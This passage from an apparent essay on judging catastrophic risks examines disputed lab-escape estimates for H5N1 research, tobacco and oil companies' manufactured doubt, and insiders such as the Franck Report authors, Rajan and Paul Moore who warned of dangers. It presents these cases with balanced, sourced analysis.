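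It is plausible that one in ten laboratory escapes goes undetected. In a simulation by Merler and colleagues, the chance that nobody would detect an escape was 5% to 15%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite a review which found that most laboratory-acquired infections had no identifiable cause, so presumably many of the mistakes that caused them went unnoticed.

The safeguards also assume that the infected person works in Fouchier's laboratory. In 2014 the CDC reported that, in three separate incidents, its staff had taken anthrax, Ebola virus and a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 out of high containment because they thought the material was harmless. People elsewhere who receive such a sample may be unvaccinated and have no reason to watch for symptoms.

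Lipsitch and Inglesby also found some double counting. Many of the workers in the American records were vaccinated against the pathogens they handled and received prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. The starting rate of 0.2% therefore already reflects some of the benefit of these protections, which Fouchier counted again when he lowered the rate.

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes a similar disagreement over an animal-disease laboratory that the US Department of Homeland Security planned to build in Kansas. The department first put the chance of an escape causing an infection at about 70% over 50 years. After criticism, it revised this to 0.11%, about 600 times lower. A committee of the National Research Council, an independent scientific adviser, objected to "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human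 error rates" and to how the department had handled failures that depend on one another.

Even someone who finds each of Fouchier's steps reasonable should doubt his final figure of 1 in 33 billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and that in that case the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his total. Accepting his figure therefore requires being almost certain that the calculation left nothing out.

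### One virus, described as dangerous and as harmless

The last step in the table, that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people, only halves the risk. It matters more because it contrasts with what Fouchier said in 2011, when he called the new virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Michael Imperiale, a member of the US advisory board that reviewed the research, complained in 2012 that Fouchier's milder description did not match the paper the board had read.

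Fouchier had some evidence for the milder description. His virus spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu did, and none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. But only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the true death rate could still be as high as 46%.

The same uncertainty applies to the benefits, which is the more serious difficulty. Lipsitch and Inglesby give an example in which only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk of the experiments then falls by a factor of four, but health officials who use the ferret mutations as a warning sign are wrong three times out of four. Fouchier answered that researchers can still learn how airborne spread works from ferrets, just as they learn about immunology from mice. That is a fair defence of the basic science, but a weaker one of the claim that the experiments help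 officials spot the next pandemic.

### Fouchier's reply and everybody's commitments

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, argued that even Fouchier's infection rate was too high for comfort once many laboratories did the work. Let p be the yearly chance of an infection escaping from one laboratory. The chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is

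1 − (1 − p)^(n × y).

| Yearly chance per laboratory | One laboratory, 10 years | 30 laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (CDC records) | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 5,000 (Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 million (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz then assumed that an escape had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic and that such a pandemic would kill 140 million people. With Fouchier's infection rate, that gives an average of 4,200 deaths over the ten years. But Fouchier put the chance of onward spread at about 1 in 100,000, which would make the average 0.4 deaths. Klotz used Fouchier's infection rate but rejected Fouchier's allowance for quarantine and other measures against spread, which accounts for nearly all of the 4,200 deaths.

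Fouchier objected in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015) that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%, and that "just over a handful" of laboratories did this research, not 30. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports a later count of 14 in 2017. Fouchier saw no reason for the CDC incidents to affect his calculation, because they had not led to infections. This is the same mistake as counting a near miss as a success, because the incidents showed that trained staff could unknowingly carry live pathogens out of containment.

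Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu strains researchers study, and that biosafety measures cannot stop somebody from removing a virus on purpose. He did not publish a new total.

Fouchier declared that he worked on these experiments, with funding from the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and that he was an inventor on a patent for a flu research technique. A high estimate could have ended the research. At a meeting in December 2014 he dismissed Lipsitch's calculations, saying "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". His own estimate appeared the following month, and nothing suggests that he didn't believe it. A sincere scientist who knows every safeguard in the building and has never seen one fail could easily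 overestimate how much each one reduces the risk.

The critics had commitments too. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already called for a moratorium on such research, and Lipsitch had co-written *The case against ‘gain-of-function’ experiments* (2014), a commentary for CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Klotz worked with an arms-control organisation, and he and Sylvester wanted a ban. None of them would have lost a laboratory if the risk had proved high, but a finding that it was negligible would have undermined their case.

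Some of Klotz and Sylvester's choices also pushed their estimate up. Their headline figure was a 27% chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years, which they called a worst case. To reach it, they applied the first Kansas assessment, which concerned foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, to flu laboratories, and assumed a 30% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.

### An estimate from outside the dispute

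The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out the risk analysis that the government had ordered. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. Klotz counted 15 laboratories affected by the NIH's funding pause. Dividing Gryphon's figures by 15 gives a rough comparison with the others:

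| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic per laboratory |
|---|---|
| Fouchier, own laboratory | 1 in 33 billion at most |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million |
| Gryphon Scientific, divided among 15 laboratories | 1 in 750,000 to 1 in 15,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 1 in 140 |

Gryphon's highest estimate is just below Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, so the critics may have overstated the risk. But even Gryphon's lowest estimate is more than 40,000 times Fouchier's. Gryphon's analysis was not fully independent, because the NIH administered it and also funded the research it assessed. That interest would more likely favour a low estimate than a high one.

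Rozell doubted that any such analysis could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about both the numbers and what counted as evidence. He suggested designing experiments that remove the hazard, for instance by using weakened viruses. Kawaoka, who ran the other laboratory at the centre of the controversy, accepted that some of the work could be done this way.

### Why nobody has the full count

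All of these estimates rely on the number of infections that laboratories report, which is almost certainly too low. A flu researcher with a fever may well assume it is ordinary flu, and many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection. If laboratories reported only a fifth of their level-3 infections, the true number would be 20 rather than the four in the CDC's records, and the starting rate would be 1% a year.

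The risk of a pandemic would not necessarily rise by the same factor. An unnoticed flu infection also started no outbreak, so many such infections would suggest that each one is less likely to spread.

The United States has no single system for reporting laboratory accidents. The CDC collects reports about select agents. Under the NIH's current guidelines, institutions that receive NIH support report accidents involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material. That limit dates from the 1970s, when scientists worried about the new technique of gene splicing. An infection with an unmodified pathogen that isn't a select agent may fall under neither system. Outsiders who know to ask can get the NIH's reports through freedom-of-information requests.

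Even when the data exist, they may lack the detail that a risk estimate needs. Klotz and Sylvester asked the CDC how many of its registered laboratories worked at level 3 and did not get the number. Fouchier wrote that a decade of flu transmission studies had no laboratory-acquired infections on record, but records from his own country, the Netherlands, may be poor evidence of that. The review that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite singled out the country for inadequate surveillance and reporting.

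Researchers also have reasons not to report an infection. A report can lead to an investigation, a pause in the work and bad publicity, and it may reveal that somebody broke a rule. If the infected worker recovers and nobody else falls ill, the laboratory loses nothing by staying silent. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed rules that would make laboratory incidents easier to count. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety policy to all biomedical laboratory research on human biohazards at institutions that receive its funding, whoever pays for the project. According to a comparison published by the NIH (2026), institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to the agency. Comments closed on 19 October. Public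 posting would help outsiders estimate the risk, but it could also make frightened researchers less willing to report accidents.

### Escapes that did happen

Documented escapes show that the danger is real, but not how often escapes happen. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to especially dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. SARS also escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004, after the original epidemic. Together, these events caused a modest number of deaths.

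The most important disputed case is the 1977 flu outbreak, in which an H1N1 strain spread around the world after a 20-year absence. Flu viruses normally mutate from year to year, but this one closely resembled strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had been stored in a freezer since then. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (2013) recounts that the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm was "convinced" that it came from a Russian laboratory working on a live vaccine. Klotz and Sylvester also list it as a laboratory escape.

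Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977. He pointed out that researchers then worked with limited containment and tested flu strains on people, so a vaccine trial could have spread the virus without any laboratory accident. He is right that 1977 is weak evidence about airtight cabinets in 2015. But he also wrote that there had been no recorded releases in more than a century of flu research, which is true only if 1977 doesn't count. Even if the virus came from a vaccine trial, flu research would still have restarted a worldwide epidemic.

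The origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute in late 2026, so it can't yet count as evidence for either side. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that investigations have centred on animals sold at a market in Wuhan, while the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) attributes the pandemic to a laboratory. Suspicion of a leak has still helped to change the rules. In July 2026 the US government announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that the policy bans funding for seven kinds of work, including making pathogens more transmissible, reviving extinct ones and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A new government board, rather than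 the funding agencies, would review doubtful projects, and violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Controls on privately funded research would need new legislation. About half of the 40 projects already suspended by the government concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken defences against disease, and Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, said its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict.

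## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

By the early 1950s, outside scientists had found that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research pointed to the same conclusion. The companies responded with *manufactured doubt*, an organised effort to make the science on a danger look unsettled when the evidence for it is strong. Oil companies later used similar methods to cast doubt on global warming.

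Smoking kills people every day and warming builds up over decades, so neither danger is a rare accident. But lawsuits and leaks have revealed an unusual amount of what tobacco and oil insiders told each other, and anyone can compare it with what they told the public.

### The tobacco companies' method

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* published an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year, researchers in New York found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the industry's response, relying largely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six major American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed to fight science with science. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to study smoking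 and health. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building.

On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *TIRC Announced*, a document in the University of California, San Francisco tobacco archive. The companies promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They also cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" to claim that lung cancer had many possible causes and that there was no proof smoking was one of them.

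The committee's chief scientist, C. C. Little, was a prominent geneticist, which gave the committee credibility. The committee soon sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up favourable studies and questioned the rest. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found from leaked company documents that lawyers helped to choose which outside research the industry paid for, and that scientific merit played little part. Some of the research was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work the industry supported, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped the tobacco companies by giving them something else to blame.

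Tobacco companies rarely needed to say that cigarettes were safe. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". It included calling for more research as the only way to settle the question. Research can always continue, so anyone who accepted that standard would never have had to act.

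The best-known document is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The proposal's author wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt a way of "establishing a controversy". A controversy was especially useful because American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987, and the industry used this rule to insist on airtime for its side.

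In 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The public learned of the memo because Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, stole it along with other documents, according to PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. By then the industry had changed its defence in individual smokers' lawsuits. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor said the companies now argued that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, though no one had proof, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

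### How true results can mislead

A company can create doubt without faking any data. Suppose that 50% of people develop some harmless-looking but serious condition anyway, and that exposure to a chemical raises this to 60%. An honest study of exposed people will sometimes find harm in half of them or fewer, purely by chance, and so make the chemical look safe. A company with enough money to study 1,000 people can divide them up in different ways:

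| People per study | Chance that a study looks reassuring | Reassuring studies the company can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37 out of 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.3 out of 10 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10 billion | none |

If the company runs 100 small studies and publishes only the 37 reassuring ones, readers will see an average harm rate of 44%, as if the chemical protected people. A regulator might start out thinking it equally likely that the chemical raises the rate to 60% or lowers it to 40%. Each harmed person then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 (60/40), and each unharmed person divides them by 1.5. In the 37 published studies, the unharmed outnumber the harmed by about 47. Since 1.5⁴⁷ is about 190 million, a regulator who took these studies at face value would wrongly put the odds that the chemical lowers the rate at about 190 million to 1.

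The company might not need to run any studies, because it could search the work of independent scientists and publicise whatever looked reassuring. If those scientists ran 100 studies of 10 people each, the harmed would outnumber the unharmed by 200 overall, but in the 37 reassuring studies the unharmed would outnumber the harmed by 47. A regulator who heard about every reassuring study from the company would therefore move towards the truth on average only if they also heard about more than 24% of all the studies directly from scientists. If the chemical raised the rate only to 55%, they would need to hear about 79%. These figures assume that the regulator counts a study twice after hearing about it twice, as people may well do. Without double counting, the 79% falls to 44%.

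Weatherall and colleagues used computer simulations to study the same process. The simulated scientists test an uncertain option that is slightly better than a familiar one, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policymakers start out sceptical and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only results that favour the worse option. In many runs, the policymakers became nearly certain that the worse option was better, even as the scientists became nearly certain of the truth. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually reached the right conclusion.

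If each policymaker followed a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often made the policymakers' beliefs worse, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. A long scientific debate could also make their beliefs worse. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one result from each side slowed the policymakers' progress, and never improved their beliefs compared with reporting results at random.

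The simulated policymakers are more gullible than many real ones, since the model leaves out any suspicion of a source that sends only good news. The model also can't show that the strategy delayed action on smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway. Weatherall and colleagues conclude only that, given their results and the historical record, the strategy is a likely cause of the delay.

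Doubt is easiest to create where evidence is scarce, as it is for rare disasters. Even a dangerous plant will probably run for decades without a disaster, and its owner can truthfully cite that record as evidence of safety without paying for a study.

### Whether sponsorship predicts results

Medical trials provide the best systematic evidence on the effects of sponsorship, because most disclose who paid. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies comparing industry-funded trials of drugs and devices with other trials. The studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded trials were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *How Basic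 Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, also found that industry-funded trials were less likely to report harms, but the 2017 review had too little data to confirm this.

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. The industry's trials did as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Sponsors can influence the result earlier, by choosing what to measure. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of heart drugs that looked successful in studies that used irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for survival. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing people. The manufacturers had funded only the first kind of study, so scientists who sincerely believed in that method got more money to use it.

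Industry-funded trials may also favour the sponsor for an innocent reason: companies drop many weak drugs early, so the ones that reach a large trial may be better than average. Comparing trials with different amounts of industry money only partly deals with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

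### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, did serious climate research of its own. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and identifies 16 projections of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

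Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, matched the observed trend within the margin of error. Some projections came from the same graph with different assumptions about emissions, and counting each graph or table once raises the result to 10 of 12, or 83%. A second test compared the warming with the heating effect of the gases, to allow for wrong guesses about future emissions, and 75% passed.

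They also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of predicting no change).

If the world warmed by 0.19°C per decade and a projection had been 0.15°C, the error would be 0.04°C, or 21% of the actual warming, and the score would be 79%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. Independent researchers had found an average of 69% for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. Exxon's scientists did about as well as everybody else, so they evidently had the same knowledge and were not just lucky.

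| Subject | Company scientists | ExxonMobil in public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether fossil fuels warm the planet | No projection allowed for zero warming | Science could not confirm significant warming from fossil fuels (2000) |
| A coming ice age | Carbon dioxide would make the Earth unusually hot (1977) | In the 1970s people "were concerned about global cooling" (2001) |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | About 2000, give or take five years (1979–1985) | Uncertainty still limited judgments about the human role (2004) |
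| Quality of climate models | "State of the art" (1985, of the company's own) | "Not competent" (2013) |
| 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide compared with 450 | 1.3°C warmer (1982) | "We do not really know" the effects (2015) |

A 1988 internal memo had proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The science was uncertain then, and the United Nations' climate panel did not declare that it had detected a human influence on the climate until 1995. But the company's scientists did not doubt that the planet would warm. They were unsure how much, and the public statements in the table all came years after the panel's declaration.

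### ExxonMobil's reply and the lawsuits

ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that those who talk about what "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It cited a New York judge who cleared it of fraud in 2019 and praised its staff's diligence. But that case was about whether the company had misled investors about how it planned for the cost of climate rules, and the judge said it was not a climate change case.

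Five of the 12 documents containing the projections were published papers, so ExxonMobil can fairly say that it did not keep all of its research secret. Supran and Oreskes have also advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. That is a reason to check their choice of quotations, but it can't have changed the temperatures they scored the projections against.

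Dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over climate change. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments on whether a 2018 suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, against ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor can go ahead. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the companies said only federal law can govern emissions that cross state borders. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions. Several justices doubted the companies' broadest argument, and some asked whether the court should hear the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it. Only eight justices took part, so a tie is possible. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could determine what happens to more than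 two dozen similar claims. The court had not ruled by early December.

In November an Oregon judge accepted the distinction Boulder's lawyer had drawn. Multnomah County (2026), which is seeking more than $51 billion from ExxonMobil and others, announced that the judge had denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss its suit. The judge reasoned that the county was suing over alleged misrepresentations, and that emissions only explained how these had led to harm. Neither court has yet considered whether the companies deceived anyone.

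Massachusetts has used its own suit to obtain more of ExxonMobil's internal documents. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the company's former programme to make fuel from algae. Weissman called a press release about the programme "patently false" and said he had told the company so. This is one witness's testimony, selected by the company's opponent. It also concerns a claim about a remedy, not about climate science. Exaggerating a remedy can make a danger seem less urgent even when nobody disputes the science.

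### Telling deception from optimism

The mortgage managers who bought extra homes before the 2008 crash evidently believed what they told their customers, but the tobacco documents are hard to read as sincere. Someone who thought cigarettes were safe would have wanted a large, decisive study to prove it, whereas controversy itself was the goal of the 1969 proposal.

Even so, that proposal's author hoped a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have believed some of the industry's case. The scientists whose work the industry funded could be entirely honest, as Hueper apparently was. An organisation can deceive people even if only a few of its members intend to, as long as those few decide which studies to fund and what to publicise.

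The case against ExxonMobil's leaders as individuals is weaker. Managers received their scientists' projections, including one in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them. But an executive who wanted the danger to be small could have found the remaining sceptics more convincing, through the kind of motivated reasoning that affects bankers and debaters. Either way, the company's public statements understated the risk relative to the evidence it had.

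Outsiders could not have told from public statements alone whether the companies were manufacturing doubt, because a company that cites only favourable studies looks much like one that honestly disagrees with the majority. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents, mostly because courts forced the companies to hand them over. Few other industries have had to release their files on a comparable scale.

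## Insiders who warned first and what happened to them

Courts made the tobacco companies open their files decades after company researchers had understood the danger. The public can learn much sooner if an insider speaks up, and sometimes only an insider can warn them. In June 1945, seven scientists on the secret American atomic bomb project sent the government a warning, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

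For a warning to change anything, somebody has to notice the danger, report it, get the message past their superiors, and convince a person with the power to act, who must then act. If each of those five steps had a 70% chance of success, only 17% of warnings would change anything. Managers overruled Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues when they warned about Challenger's seals, and the warning went no further. Bob Peurifoy's warning about old nuclear bombs reached the Pentagon but was delayed for years.

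### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

Economists have counted who exposes corporate fraud, though nobody has done the same for warnings about catastrophes. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined frauds reported between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 19% of them, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 6%. The published version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), covers 216 frauds and puts the employees' share at 17%.

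In their draft, Dyck and colleagues called it a paradox that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a strong incentive to expose fraud but seldom do, while employees have the information but little to gain from exposing it.

Whistleblowers also have a lot to lose. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. That figure relies on their own accounts and omits whistleblowers who stayed anonymous, who may have escaped punishment for that reason. Even if the true share were half as large, most people with a mortgage would hesitate to come forward.

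Money affects whether insiders come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can usually claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies often bill the government, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries. The 2007 draft found no increase in frivolous lawsuits, which critics say rewards encourage. More recent research on lawsuits under the same law found that larger rewards increased both the number of cases and the share that settled.

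Suppose speaking up would certainly cost an employee $300,000 in earnings, and the government would recover $10 million if it won. A 15% reward would be worth $1.5 million, so the employee would come out ahead on average if the chance of winning were above 20%. Someone who warns that a reactor or a laboratory is too dangerous usually has no such prospect, because the reward comes out of money recovered for past wrongdoing. There may have been no wrongdoing, and the disaster hasn't happened. Investigators can also check a false set of accounts much more easily than a claim that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

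### Scientists who foresaw the arms race

Leo Szilard, one of the seven who signed the Franck Report, had helped start the project he now worried about. He conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. By 1945 he was working at the project's laboratory in Chicago.

On 1 June the committee advising the government on the bomb concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the Chicago scientists formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck soon after hearing this. They finished their report on 11 June.

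The Franck Report argued that other countries could work out how to build an atomic bomb, perhaps within ten years, so secrecy would protect the United States only briefly. It called for a public demonstration instead of an attack on a city (Wellerstein 2012). It warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries would need to agree on international control, and that an arms race would follow.

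Franck took the report to Washington to deliver it to the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, sent a covering letter objecting that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. Compton also sat on a panel of four senior project scientists. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the panel concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government's committee sided with the panel on 21 June, ten days after the report left Chicago.

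The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the Chicago scientists were right that secrecy would delay rivals only briefly. Whether their advice would have prevented the arms race is much less clear, because Soviet spies were already inside the American project and Stalin had a bomb programme of his own. The officials who rejected the report had conflicting advice from two groups of scientists inside the project and followed the more senior group.

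Signing didn't ruin the authors. Glenn Seaborg later ran the Atomic Energy Commission for ten years.

### An unwelcome paper for central bankers

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper to many of the world's leading central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The meeting was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan (2005) argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take too much risk, especially risks that seldom go wrong.

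Suppose a fund earns an extra 2% a year by insuring other investors against a crash, but has a 1 in 25 chance each year of losing 60%. The bet is a bad one, because the expected loss of 2.4% a year is more than the extra 2% the fund earns. But its manager has about a four in five chance of getting through five years without a crash, collecting bonuses and looking more skilful than cautious rivals. Those rivals then come under pressure to make the same bet, and when a crash comes, it hits all of them at once.

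Kohn (2005), a Federal Reserve governor, disagreed with Rajan in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the view that private interest and new technology would generally make people better off in a stable economy. He thought new financial products had made the system more resilient by spreading risk. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite".

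The people with the power to act heard Rajan's warning directly and didn't believe it. Many had helped build the system he was criticising, which gave them a reason to resist. They also had some evidence on their side. Recessions had been mild for two decades, and banks had come through the collapse of technology shares after 2000 in good shape. Rajan had identified an incentive but could not say when, or even whether, it would cause a crisis.

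Raghuram Rajan suffered very little for speaking out. He had a professorship at the University of Chicago to return to and later became governor of India's central bank. He was a borderline insider, because his career depended on the good opinion of economists and officials but not on bank profits.

### The risk manager HBOS dismissed

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British mortgage bank, where his job was to check whether executives followed the regulator's rules. According to The Herald, Moore maintained that after he presented critical research to the board and its audit committee, the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004. Crosby said a reorganisation had made Moore redundant. Moore replied that this was impossible because the regulator required banks to have somebody in his role.

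Moore took his concerns to the regulator, the Financial Services Authority. HBOS asked its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG rejected his allegations, and the regulator accepted that result. Crosby was already on the regulator's board and later became its deputy chairman. Moore accepted a settlement that stopped him from speaking publicly.

Moore got a hearing in February 2009, after the government had rescued HBOS and Lloyds had taken it over. StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes his memo to a parliamentary committee, in which he compared himself to "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reports that Crosby resigned from the regulator almost at once. Two other former heads of HBOS, Andy Hornby and Lord Stevenson, denied Moore's claims, according to Property Week.

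Moore wrote in the memo that he "certainly knew" the bank was going too fast, but he wrote this after the collapse. Much of his evidence concerned a sales culture that pushed unsuitable products on customers, whereas the bank's largest losses came from loans to companies, especially in property. He seems to have been right that nobody at HBOS could restrain the executives, but not to have identified the loans that would sink the bank. Every other risk manager there could see what had happened to him, which may have done more damage than losing his advice.

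### A pause over a danger that later looked small

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg had already put off his plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. The biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

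Researchers generally respected the pause. In February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in June 1976. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. By Campos's account, the scientists didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned that they could be liable for leaks.

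The danger then began to look small. Experiments showed that a tumour virus's DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself, and the government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

This doesn't make the pause a mistake. It delayed the research by about seven months, when nobody had the data to rule out serious harm, and the scientists could restart whenever they were satisfied. Everyone was supposed to stop at once, so a laboratory that stopped didn't have to let its rivals publish first. Moore, however, could not make other banks slow down along with HBOS.

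### Biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had long hoped to make one themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

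The researchers reasoned that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or attack a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness and common bacteria can live on them. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants at the same time, and even if doctors could treat some patients, nobody could treat the world's forests. The researchers thought the ability to build such an organism was at least a decade away.

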